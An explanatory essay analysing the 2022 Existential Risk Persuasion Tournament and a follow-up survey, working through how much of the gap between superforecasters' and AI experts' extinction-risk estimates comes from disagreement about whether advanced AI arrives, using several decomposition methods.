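# How much of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction risk comes from disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive

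## What did the 2022 tournament find, and who disagreed with whom?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The median AI expert put the chance at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

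Superforecasters may have given lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts because they doubted that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would exist by 2100, or because they expected such AI but thought people would survive it. The distinction matters because news of faster AI progress should reduce disagreement about whether such AI will arrive, but might not change disagreement about how dangerous it would be.

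### What kind of numbers these are

A median is the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order of size. The AI experts' median was 3%, so half of them gave 3% or more and half gave 3% or less. One person answering 90% hardly shifts a median, but a median also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. A group in near-perfect agreement can have the same median as a group with many answers close to zero and many above 20%.

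The experts' median is 2.62 percentage points higher than the superforecasters', or nearly eight times as large (own calculations from the published medians). In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, FRI's research director, saw a use for both measures. The ratio matters in cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so an eightfold difference in probability becomes an eightfold difference in expected damage. A policymaker who wants to keep a risk under, say, 5% needs to know where the estimates lie in absolute terms.

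A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Someone who gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 4% chance if it does, puts the overall risk at 2%, assuming advanced AI poses no risk unless it arrives. Someone who is certain that advanced AI will arrive, and gives it a 2% chance of killing everyone, reaches the same figure. The headline medians are overall risks of this kind, so they are not enough to identify the source of the gap. The XPT had no conditional questions about AI extinction, though FRI asked participants some in a later survey.

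### How the tournament worked

Before the XPT, many people who wanted numbers for these risks cited the personal estimates in the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, wanted forecasts from many people using the same definitions. The team spent about six months writing those definitions. An AI catastrophe meant an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humans within five years. AI extinction meant that AI causes human extinction or reduces the population below 5,000. Both thresholds are high. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), doubted that anything in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe, because the deaths from the Black Death and the Mongol conquests were each spread over decades.

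The full report, *Forecasting existential risks* by Karger and colleagues (2023), covers 169 forecasters. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with FRI, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The two totals are almost certainly swapped, and the tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including about 30 AI experts.

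Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from different fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team to debate. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update its own once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and FRI paid the winners cash prizes, which is why the tournament's name includes "persuasion".

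The tournament had 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy (2023), who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers. Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

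### Who counted as an AI expert

The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), sought people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The organizers also wrote to people in academic labs, industry and think tanks, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI took more experts on AI than on climate change, for example, because it had more questions about AI.

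Karger called the result a convenience sample, meaning it consists of people who were willing to take part, not a random draw from a defined population of experts. The experts may have been younger than the word suggests, and a good number had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. According to the full report's figures, as quoted by readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among AI experts alone could be higher or lower.

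The AI experts may have known little about building AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, reported afterwards noticing no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, in a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, so this is weak evidence about the whole group. Still, given how FRI advertised the tournament and sorted participants, the "AI experts" probably included more people who had studied or written about AI and its risks than people who trained models for a living.

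It is unclear whether these selection effects widen or narrow the measured gap. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts most alarmed about AI may have felt too busy to spend months on a tournament, and three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If the tournament missed the most worried experts and the least worried superforecasters, the true gap is wider than the measured one. But the experts' ties to effective altruism would raise their estimates above those of AI researchers in general, making the measured gap too wide. Karger was somewhat reassured that the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys, though people who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys.

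### The forecasts

Hadshar gives these medians for the whole of each group:

| Outcome | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

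Accounts of the XPT sometimes confuse these medians with another pair, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those are forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the 6% comes from experts in all fields.

The relative gap narrows as the deadline moves later. The experts' median for AI extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100 (own calculation). The experts' figure for 2050 is more than a third of their figure for 2100, while the superforecasters' is about a twelfth. The superforecasters' numbers would look like this if they simply expected advanced AI later than the experts do, and much the same if they expected it on the experts' schedule but thought it would take decades to become dangerous.

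The experts' median probability for AI extinction by 2100 is a quarter of their median for AI catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth (own calculation, which is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other). So both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, and they had similar views on what share would. They seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity in the first place.

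Experts and superforecasters gave practically the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, about 0.004% by 2100. They disagreed about nuclear extinction, which nuclear experts put at around 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%. Karger thought the groups agree where the historical record supplies a base rate (how often such events have happened before) and disagree where it doesn't.

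The absolute levels of these forecasts call for caution, because the public's answers changed greatly with how the question was presented. FRI put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. When the same people were shown a list of rare events with their known probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger noted that some respondents may only have been picking the smallest number offered. FRI had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, or at least more settled views. So nobody knows how much of the gap between those two groups reflects different habits in putting numbers on "unlikely".

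### Why the scoring cannot show who is right

A forecasting tournament normally pays participants for accuracy once the outcome is known, which no one can yet do for questions about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, named slow feedback on accuracy as one of the features that make existential risk a poor fit for forecasting tournaments. The XPT used reciprocal scoring to get around this problem. On each long-range question, participants gave their own forecast and predicted what superforecasters and experts in the field would say. FRI rewarded them for how close those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts. Participants' own long-range forecasts, which supply the headline medians, earned no reward.

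The idea is that someone trying to guess what careful forecasters will conclude has to work through the same evidence. An experiment by FRI researchers with 1,500 members of the public gives this some support. The researchers asked one group for forecasts on short-range questions, paid a second group for accuracy, and paid a third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one.

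In the XPT, people with high reciprocal scores tended to forecast less risk. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, had a median forecast of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, below the median for all superforecasters. For AI catastrophe, the two groups' medians were 1.82% and 3%.

The scores are weak evidence that the better forecasters sided with the superforecasters. The top fifth of the AI experts was five people, so its median is one person's answer. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The main problem is that the score measures how well someone knows other people's opinions,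 so a person could score well even if both groups are badly wrong about 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that have already resolved. It found that superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk, so these results don't settle the disagreement either. Experts did better on AI progress, giving the eventual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. This is evidence against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't test their view of what AI would do to people.

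### How little the groups converged

FRI had hoped that months of argument would bring the groups together. At the first stage, the AI experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.62 percentage points, while the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8 (own calculation). All of the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters also lowered their median, further from the view of the experts who were trying to persuade them.

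Even the experts' shift may owe little to persuasion. About 51% of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to readers quoting the report. Karger thought the dropouts made it much harder to measure how much people changed their minds, though they were less of a problem for the final medians, and he did not want to put much weight on the narrowing of the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially moved the other. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed and had little fear of being embarrassed by a result so many decades away. They add that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

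The format probably made it harder for participants to persuade each other. They argued in writing on an online platform, mostly with strangers identified by usernames. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion made no further progress. McCluskey thought that 59 questions spread participants' efforts at persuasion too thin, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements about AI.

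Alexander went further, arguing that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. Alexander had a stake in this, having put the risk of AI extinction at 33% before the results came out. Still, the objection is fair, because if it holds, the gap might reflect unfamiliarity more than considered disagreement. Karger replied that critics can say the same of any such study, and that the XPT had drawn more engagement from its participants than earlier work had. FRI later tested the objection in a 2023 project that gave a smaller group much more time on AI alone.

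According to the teams' written summaries, the groups disagreed mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time and whether it would have any plausible means of killing so many people. Readers and participants weighed these issues differently. Alexander noted that most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100, and thought the main dispute was over whether it would then cause a catastrophe. McCluskey had the impression that the teams were deeply divided over whether AI would have a big impact this century, and guessed that about half of that division was about how powerful AI would become.

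## How can a gap between two risk estimates be split into arrival and conditional parts?

A guess like McCluskey's can be checked with arithmetic if forecasters estimate not only the overall risk but also how likely advanced AI is to arrive by some date and how likely extinction is if it does. Even then, one defensible method can attribute several times more of the gap to disagreement about arrival than another.

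### The formula

Advanced AI either arrives by the chosen date or it doesn't. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the average of the risks in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

risk = p × c1 + (1 − p) × c0

Here p, the arrival probability, is the chance that a stated kind of advanced AI exists by a stated date. The conditional risk, c1, is the chance of extinction caused by AI if such AI has arrived by then, and c0 is the chance if it hasn't.

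c0 can be above zero because AI can cause extinction without counting as having arrived. This can happen when the deadline for arrival falls before the deadline for extinction. If a survey asks about advanced AI by 2070 and extinction by 2100, then AI that arrives in 2080 and kills everyone in 2090 counts towards c0. So does extinction caused by weaker systems, such as a program that can design a pathogen but can't do most human jobs. If "arrival" means a year of exceptionally fast economic growth, then AI that kills everyone before the growth begins also counts towards c0.

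The arrival probability also has to allow for futures in which something else, such as a nuclear war, stops AI development. Forecasters who assume that no such event happens will give a value of p that is too high for the formula. The LessWrong post *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* argues against forecasting the date of advanced AI on that assumption.

### Why the order of the swaps matters

Suppose two invented groups, A and B, hold these views, and both put c0 at zero:

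| Group | Arrival probability (p) | Conditional risk (c1) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |

One way to split the gap of 7 percentage points is to change A's numbers to B's one at a time. Raising A's arrival probability to 80% increases the overall risk from 1% to 1.6%, so arrival accounts for 0.6 points. Raising the conditional risk to 10% then adds the other 6.4 points.

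In the reverse order, raising A's conditional risk to 10% lifts the overall risk from 1% to 5%, which is 4 points. Raising the arrival probability then lifts it from 5% to 8%, so arrival accounts for 3 points. With the same estimates, arrival's share of the gap is 9% in the first order and 43% in the reverse order.

This happens because the formula multiplies the two numbers. An extra 30 points of arrival probability adds 0.6 points to the risk if arrival is 2% likely to cause extinction, and 3 points if it is 10% likely to. The 2.4-point difference equals the gap in arrival probability multiplied by the gap in conditional risk (30% × 8%), so it would be zero if the groups agreed about either one.

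Economists know this problem from the Oaxaca–Blinder method, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. It splits wage gaps into a part due to workers' characteristics and a part due to how employers reward those characteristics. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) explains that the original method assigns the whole joint effect to one factor or the other. This choice can change the results a lot when the joint effect is large, and in the invented example the joint effect is about a third of the gap.

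Each order is still right for some purpose. The 0.6 points are how much A's estimate would rise if it adopted B's arrival probability and kept its own view of the danger, and the 3 points are how much B's estimate would fall if it adopted A's arrival probability. The 0.6 points are therefore the relevant figure for someone trying to raise A's estimate by proving that advanced AI is coming, and they suggest the effect would be small.

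### Two ways to get a single answer

One remedy is to average the two orders. Arrival then accounts for 1.8 of the 7 points (the average of 0.6 and 3), or 26%, and conditional risk accounts for 5.2 points, or 74%. The same result comes from weighting each disagreement by the average of the two groups' values for the other number:

arrival part = (difference in p) × (average c1) = 30% × 6% = 1.8 points

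conditional part = (difference in c1) × (average p) = 8% × 65% = 5.2 points

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published this method in 1955 for comparing populations' death rates. One town may have more deaths per thousand people than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of Oaxaca–Blinder, and that the two are equivalent when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory factors are categories, and the regression is linear. Extinction and the arrival of advanced AI are both yes-or-no matters, so they fit. Kitagawa's version needs only each group's rates, not individual records, which makes it useful for working from published summaries.

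The same average appears in other fields. de Boer and Rodrigues (2019), in *Decomposition analysis*, trace it to Bennet's 1920 proposal for splitting a change in spending into price and quantity parts. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, confirms that for two factors, averaging the two orders gives the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could join.

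The case for the Shapley value is that it alone has four properties people tend to want, which Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) list in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*. The parts add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never affects the outcome gets nothing, and the parts scale and add in line with the outcome. In one of their worked examples, two variables are multiplied together and each gets half of the product.

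That half is a convention for treating the factors alike and doesn't follow from either group's beliefs. Dietzenbacher and Los (1998), in *Structural decomposition techniques*, calculated 24 equally valid splits of economic changes in the Netherlands between 1986 and 1992, and the results varied widely. They concluded that using midpoint weights "only conceals the problem". It is safer to report the 1.8 points here with the range, 0.6 to 3.

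The other remedy is to split the ratio between the two risks instead of the difference. B's risk is 8 times A's. B's arrival probability is 1.6 times A's and its conditional risk is 5 times A's, and 1.6 × 5 = 8, so nothing is left over to share out. The order doesn't matter either, because raising A's arrival probability to B's multiplies the risk by 1.6 whatever the conditional risk is. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

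ln 8 = ln 1.6 + ln 5, or 2.08 = 0.47 + 1.61

Arrival's share is 0.47 ÷ 2.08, or about 23%. To convert this share to percentage points, de Boer and Rodrigues use the logarithmic mean of the two risks, which is their difference divided by the logarithm of their ratio. Here the mean is 7 ÷ 2.08, or 3.37 points. Multiplying each logarithm by 3.37 gives about 1.6 points for arrival and 5.4 for conditional risk.

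The symmetric average is suited to finding how many of the 7 points come from each disagreement, and the log-ratio split to explaining why one estimate is eight times the other.

The choice of method often makes little difference. De Boer (2018), in *Energy and environmental studies*, split changes in Dutch carbon dioxide emissions into five factors and got very similar results with the averaging and logarithmic methods. But emissions probably change by modest ratios, while forecasts of extinction can differ a hundredfold. If A's conditional risk were 0.02% instead of 2%, the symmetric average would put arrival's share at 19% and the log-ratio split would put it at 7%. The log-ratio split assigns more of the gap to conditional risk as one group's conditional risk gets closer to zero.

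### Including the risk without arrival

Now suppose that c0 isn't zero, and that A puts it at 0.2% and B at 1%. A's overall risk rises to 1.1% and B's to 8.2%, so the gap becomes 7.1 points. Kitagawa's averages now give three parts:

arrival part = (difference in p) × (average c1 − average c0) = 30% × 5.4% = 1.62 points

conditional part = (difference in c1) × (average p) = 8% × 65% = 5.2 points

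no-arrival part = (difference in c0) × (1 − average p) = 0.8% × 35% = 0.28 points

Arrival's share falls from 26% to 23%. Arrival raises the danger by the difference between c1 and c0, so a disagreement about arrival matters less to people who think they would be in danger from AI anyway. If c1 and c0 are equal, the disagreement doesn't matter at all.

The simple log-ratio split no longer works, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. De Boer and Rodrigues's formula avoids this problem by splitting each product separately, here p × c1 and (1 − p) × c0, and then adding the pieces. It assigns 1.45 of the 7.1 points, or 20%, to arrival.

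If a survey has no question about c0, rearranging the formula recovers it:

c0 = (risk − p × c1) ÷ (1 − p)

For B this is (8.2% − 8%) ÷ 0.2, or 1%, the correct value. If B had rounded its overall risk to 8%, the result would be zero. Because the calculation divides a small remainder by a number that may also be small, ordinary rounding can reduce c0 to zero or greatly inflate it.

### What goes wrong with medians

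A population's death rate really is the weighted average of the death rates in its age groups, which is why Kitagawa's method works on group figures. A median forecast has no such structure. The formula holds for any one person whose forecasts are consistent, but it can fail for a group's medians even if it holds for every member. Take three invented forecasters, X, Y and Z, who all put c0 at zero:

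| Forecaster | Arrival probability | Conditional risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Y | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Z | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 0.5% |

The median arrival probability and median conditional risk are the same as group A's and multiply to 1%, but the median overall risk is 0.5%. The three medians come from different people. Y has the middle arrival probability, Z the middle conditional risk and X the middle overall risk.

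The error can be in either direction. If X and Y swap conditional risks, the medians in the two middle columns stay the same, and so does their product, but the median overall risk rises to 1.8%. Calculating c0 from these medians then gives 1.6%, although all three forecasters put it at zero. The same calculation with the original table gives minus 1%, which is impossible.

Means don't solve the problem. In the table, the mean arrival probability times the mean conditional risk is 1.25%, but the mean overall risk is 0.85%. A few high answers can also raise a mean substantially, and Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that means mislead when the uncertainty in conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. Geometric means multiply correctly (both methods give 0.61% here), but calculating them requires everyone's individual answers, and a single answer of zero makes the geometric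 mean zero.

With individual answers, a researcher could avoid the problem by pairing every member of A with every member of B, splitting the gap for each pair and averaging the results. This splits the gap between the groups' mean risks exactly, though high answers still dominate the means. Splitting the variance across individual forecasters would answer a different question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* separates decomposition from regression for the same reason, noting that race may explain much about who is poor in a given year without explaining why the poverty rate changed between two years.

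If only medians are available, a researcher can at least multiply the median arrival probability by the median conditional risk and compare the product with the published median risk. If the two differ widely, the split is a rough estimate at best. A close match is reassuring but could be a coincidence.

### Learning that AI has arrived is different from making it arrive

Even if one person's forecasts are perfectly consistent, their conditional probabilities may not show what would happen if somebody brought the condition about. The blogger dynomight explains why in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, which discusses markets where people bet on what will happen if some other event occurs. Prices in these markets reflect what traders would expect on learning that the event had occurred. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of a bet on whether the United States will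 suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton becomes president. The price could be high because voters prefer Clinton when war already looks close, even if electing her wouldn't make an attack more likely.

The same goes for c1. Suppose group A considers two scenarios for AI research. The first, with a 25% chance, is a fast race with weak oversight, in which advanced AI is certain to arrive by the date and has a 3% chance of killing everyone. The second, with a 75% chance, is slow and careful progress, in which advanced AI has a one-in-three chance of arriving by the date and, if it arrives, a 1% chance of killing everyone. The probability of arrival is then 50%, half from each scenario, so the conditional risk is 2%. Both figures match group A's original numbers.

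A would raise its probability of a race from 25% to 50% if it learned that advanced AI had arrived by the date, which is why its conditional risk is 2%. If someone could make AI arrive by the date without changing how research goes, the chance of a race would stay at 25% and the risk would be 1.5%. The conditional risk is half a percentage point higher because early arrival is evidence of a race.

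So the 0.6-point increase from the earlier swap is a poor guide to how A would respond to news. The swap raised A's arrival probability to 80% and kept its conditional risk at 2%, but real news would probably change both. If A came to think a race was 70% likely, its arrival probability would rise to 80% and its overall risk would rise by 1.2 points, to 2.2%. If A instead learned that slow, careful research was much more likely to succeed than it had thought, its arrival probability could also rise to 80%, but its overall risk would rise by only 0.3 points, to 1.3%.

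It also means that two groups answering the same conditional question may be picturing different futures. Someone who expects advanced AI in the 2040s can assume it arrives by 2070 without changing much else, but someone who expects it in the 2150s has to imagine a surprising breakthrough, perhaps one that caught governments unprepared. Some of what the formula counts as disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how, and how suddenly, advanced AI would arrive.

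## What does the split give on the survey taken after the tournament?

In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked XPT participants how likely advanced AI is to arrive and how likely extinction is if it does, the two numbers needed to calculate the split. Based on their answers, disagreement about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2070 accounts for about a fifth of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The answers have enough faults that it is safer to say the share is probably less than half.

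### The questions and the medians

FRI ran the survey from November 2022 to February 2023 and asked about two kinds of advanced AI. AGI counted as having arrived if "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or if AI had changed the world about as profoundly in some other way. Transformative AI (TAI) counted as having arrived if world output in any year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. For each kind, respondents estimated the chance that it would arrive by 2070, and the chance of human extinction by 2100 if it did.

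Hadshar reports the extinction figures, and a companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, has the arrival figures:

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.75% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

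The superforecaster column covers 78 people. The expert column covers 23, except in the first row, where it covers 21. That row gives the tournament forecasts of the people who later took the survey. Their medians are lower than the full groups' (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts), but the experts' median is still about nine times the superforecasters'.

FRI also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share, so the superforecasters didn't dismiss the subject despite their low probabilities.

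### The split for AGI

Multiplying each group's arrival probability by its conditional risk gives the part of its extinction risk that comes from futures with AGI by 2070 (all the splits of this survey are own calculations from the published medians):

superforecasters: 13% × 1% = 0.13%

AI experts: 20% × 6% = 1.2%

The products differ by 1.07 percentage points. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' arrival probability and kept their own view of the danger, their product would rise by only 0.07 points, to 0.2%. If they had already adopted the experts' conditional risk, the same change in arrival probability would add 0.42 points. So arrival accounts for 7% of the gap in one order and 39% in the other. The symmetric average of the two orders gives:

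arrival part = 7% × 3.5% = 0.245 points

conditional part = 5% × 16.5% = 0.825 points

On this method arrival explains 23% of the gap and conditional risk 77%. The log-ratio split gives nearly the same answer. The experts' product is 9.2 times the superforecasters', their arrival probability is 1.54 times as high and their conditional risk is 6 times as high:

ln 9.2 = ln 1.54 + ln 6, or 2.22 = 0.43 + 1.79

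Arrival's share is 0.43 ÷ 2.22, or 19%.

Both methods give a low share because the groups' arrival probabilities were fairly close. Neither group expected AGI by 2070. For arrival to explain half of the gap, the experts would have had to put AGI by 2070 at 78%, so that the ratio between the groups' arrival probabilities matched the sixfold ratio between their conditional risks.

### The split for TAI

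The same steps give a different answer for TAI:

superforecasters: 3.75% × 1% = 0.0375%

AI experts: 15% × 3% = 0.45%

The gap is 0.4125 points, and the symmetric average divides it as follows:

arrival part = 11.25% × 2% = 0.225 points

conditional part = 2% × 9.375% = 0.1875 points

In the survey taken after the tournament, disagreement about arrival explains 55% of the gap, with a range of 27% to 82% depending on which disagreement is counted first. The log-ratio split gives 56%. The experts thought explosive economic growth was four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but thought extinction was only three times as likely if that growth happened.

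The 55% covers only a small part of the dispute, so it doesn't show that the dispute is mainly about arrival. The superforecasters' TAI product is a sixth of their total risk of AI extinction, and the experts' is a little under a quarter of theirs. Both groups placed most of the extinction risk in futures where the economy never grows fast enough to count as TAI before 2070. The AGI products cover more of the risk, at 58% of the superforecasters' total and 60% of the experts'.

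### Counting the risk without arrival by 2070

To split the whole gap in total risk, which is 1.775 points among the people who took the survey, the calculation needs c0, the risk of AI extinction if AGI has not arrived by 2070. FRI didn't ask for it, but it follows from the other three numbers:

superforecasters: (0.225% − 0.13%) ÷ 0.87 = 0.11%

AI experts: (2% − 1.2%) ÷ 0.8 = 1%

The three parts for AGI are then:

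arrival part = 7% × (3.5% − 0.55%) = 0.21 points

conditional part = 5% × 16.5% = 0.825 points

no-arrival part = 0.89% × 83.5% = 0.74 points

For TAI, c0 comes to 0.19% for the superforecasters and 1.82% for the experts. As shares of the 1.775 points, the results are:

| Source of the gap | AGI | TAI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2070 | 12% | 6% |
| Conditional risk | 46% | 11% |
| Risk without arrival by 2070 | 42% | 83% |

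So under the TAI definition, arrival no longer appears important once the calculation covers the whole gap. De Boer and Rodrigues's logarithmic formula gives similar shares for AGI, at 10%, 49% and 41%.

The 42% is harder to interpret than the other two numbers for AGI because it includes both extinction caused by AI that falls short of AGI and futures where AGI arrives in, say, 2080 and kills everyone by 2100. Both groups may have thought AGI was likely to arrive that late. In the tournament, FRI had asked whether the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and Hadshar gives medians for 2100 of about 75% among superforecasters and 87% among AI experts, though only five AI experts answered.

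Some of the 42% is therefore probably disagreement about arrival between 2070 and 2100. Arrival would explain 12% of the total gap if none of the 42% were such disagreement, and 54% if all of it were. If we guess that arrival explains the same share of the 42% as it does of the AGI products (23%), the total comes to about 21%, close to the simple split.

The c0 estimates are also fragile. If the superforecasters' median conditional risk had been 1.75% instead of 1%, the product of that risk and their probability of arrival would have exceeded their total risk, making c0 negative. For the experts, a conditional risk of just over 10% would have done the same.

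### Extinction by AI, or by anything?

In the tournament, FRI asked specifically about extinction caused by AI. In the survey, as Hadshar quotes it, FRI told respondents to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and asked, "What is the probability of human extinction by [2100/2200]?" FRI labels the answers "AI Extinction risk", but the question gave no further details on extinction, so read literally, it also covers extinction from nuclear war, pandemics or any other cause.

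The superforecasters' median answer was 1%, the same as their tournament median for extinction from any cause by 2100. One of Hadshar's main findings is that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecasts of AI extinction, from 0.225% to 1%, if AGI or TAI arrives by 2070. But if respondents answered about extinction from any cause, the 1% should be compared with their any-cause forecast, and the increase may be zero.

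The experts' 6% also equals the Forecasting Research Institute's published median for extinction from any cause, but this match means less because the published figure covers experts in all fields.

The AI experts' median forecast of extinction was 6% if AGI arrives and 3% if TAI arrives. Someone who ignored the condition and repeated a general forecast would have given the same number twice, so the experts were probably thinking about what each kind of AI would do. The superforecasters' median was 1% both times, which fits either reading of the question. Because 1% is a popular round number, the matching medians are weak evidence that they meant extinction from any cause.

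A forecaster's probability of extinction from any cause should be at least as high as their probability of extinction from AI. On the literal reading, 1% and 6% are therefore upper limits on the conditional risk from AI. A careful version of Hadshar's claim would then be that assuming AGI raises superforecasters' forecasts of AI extinction at most about fourfold, and possibly not at all.

The ambiguity does less damage to the split, because taking out the other risks lowers both groups' conditional figures. A crude correction is to subtract each group's non-AI risk, measured as its any-cause median minus its AI median in the full tournament. This leaves 0.38% for superforecasters (1% minus 0.62%) and 3% for experts (6% minus 3%). It assumes that AGI leaves the other dangers unchanged, and it uses the any-cause forecast of experts in all fields as a substitute for that of the AI experts. The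 groups may also have read the question differently, so there are four cases:

| Who answered about any cause | Superforecasters' conditional AI risk | Experts' conditional AI risk | Arrival share (log-ratio) | Arrival share (symmetric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 6% | 19% | 23% |
| Both groups | 0.38% | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| Superforecasters only | 0.38% | 6% | 14% | 19% |
| Experts only | 1% | 3% | 28% | 30% |

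Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive accounts for less than a third of the gap in every case. The three-part split varies much more from case to case. If both groups answered about extinction from any cause, the share from disagreement about the risk without AGI by 2070 grows from 42% of the total gap to 73%, and the share from disagreement about arrival by 2070 shrinks to 3%.

### A contradiction in the TAI answers

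The TAI figures have a separate problem. FRI's definition of TAI doesn't mention AI, only the size of the world economy. In the same survey, FRI also asked whether world output would exceed 115% of its earlier peak in any year by 2100. A boom before 2070 is also a boom before 2100, so nobody should give the second question a lower probability than the first. But Hadshar's medians fall for every group:

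| Group | TAI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.75% | 3% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |
| Experts in all fields | 16% | 10% |

The superforecasters' difference is small enough to ignore. The AI experts gave the longer period a third of the probability they gave the shorter one. There were 23 respondents both times, so a change in who answered is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made the experts think of powerful technology in general, while the question that asked only about growth made them think of history, in which the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

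Using the growth answers instead of the TAI answers as arrival probabilities lowers arrival's share of the gap between the products from 55% to about a third. Using the answers FRI collected to the growth question in the tournament would instead raise that share to between 62% and 67%. The five AI experts who answered it there and later took the survey had a median of 25%, compared with 2.75% for superforecasters. An estimate is not much use if it can move from a third to two-thirds because of a change in wording or in which handful of experts answered. The AGI figures deserve more weight, though FRI asked no second question that could reveal the same kind of contradiction in them.

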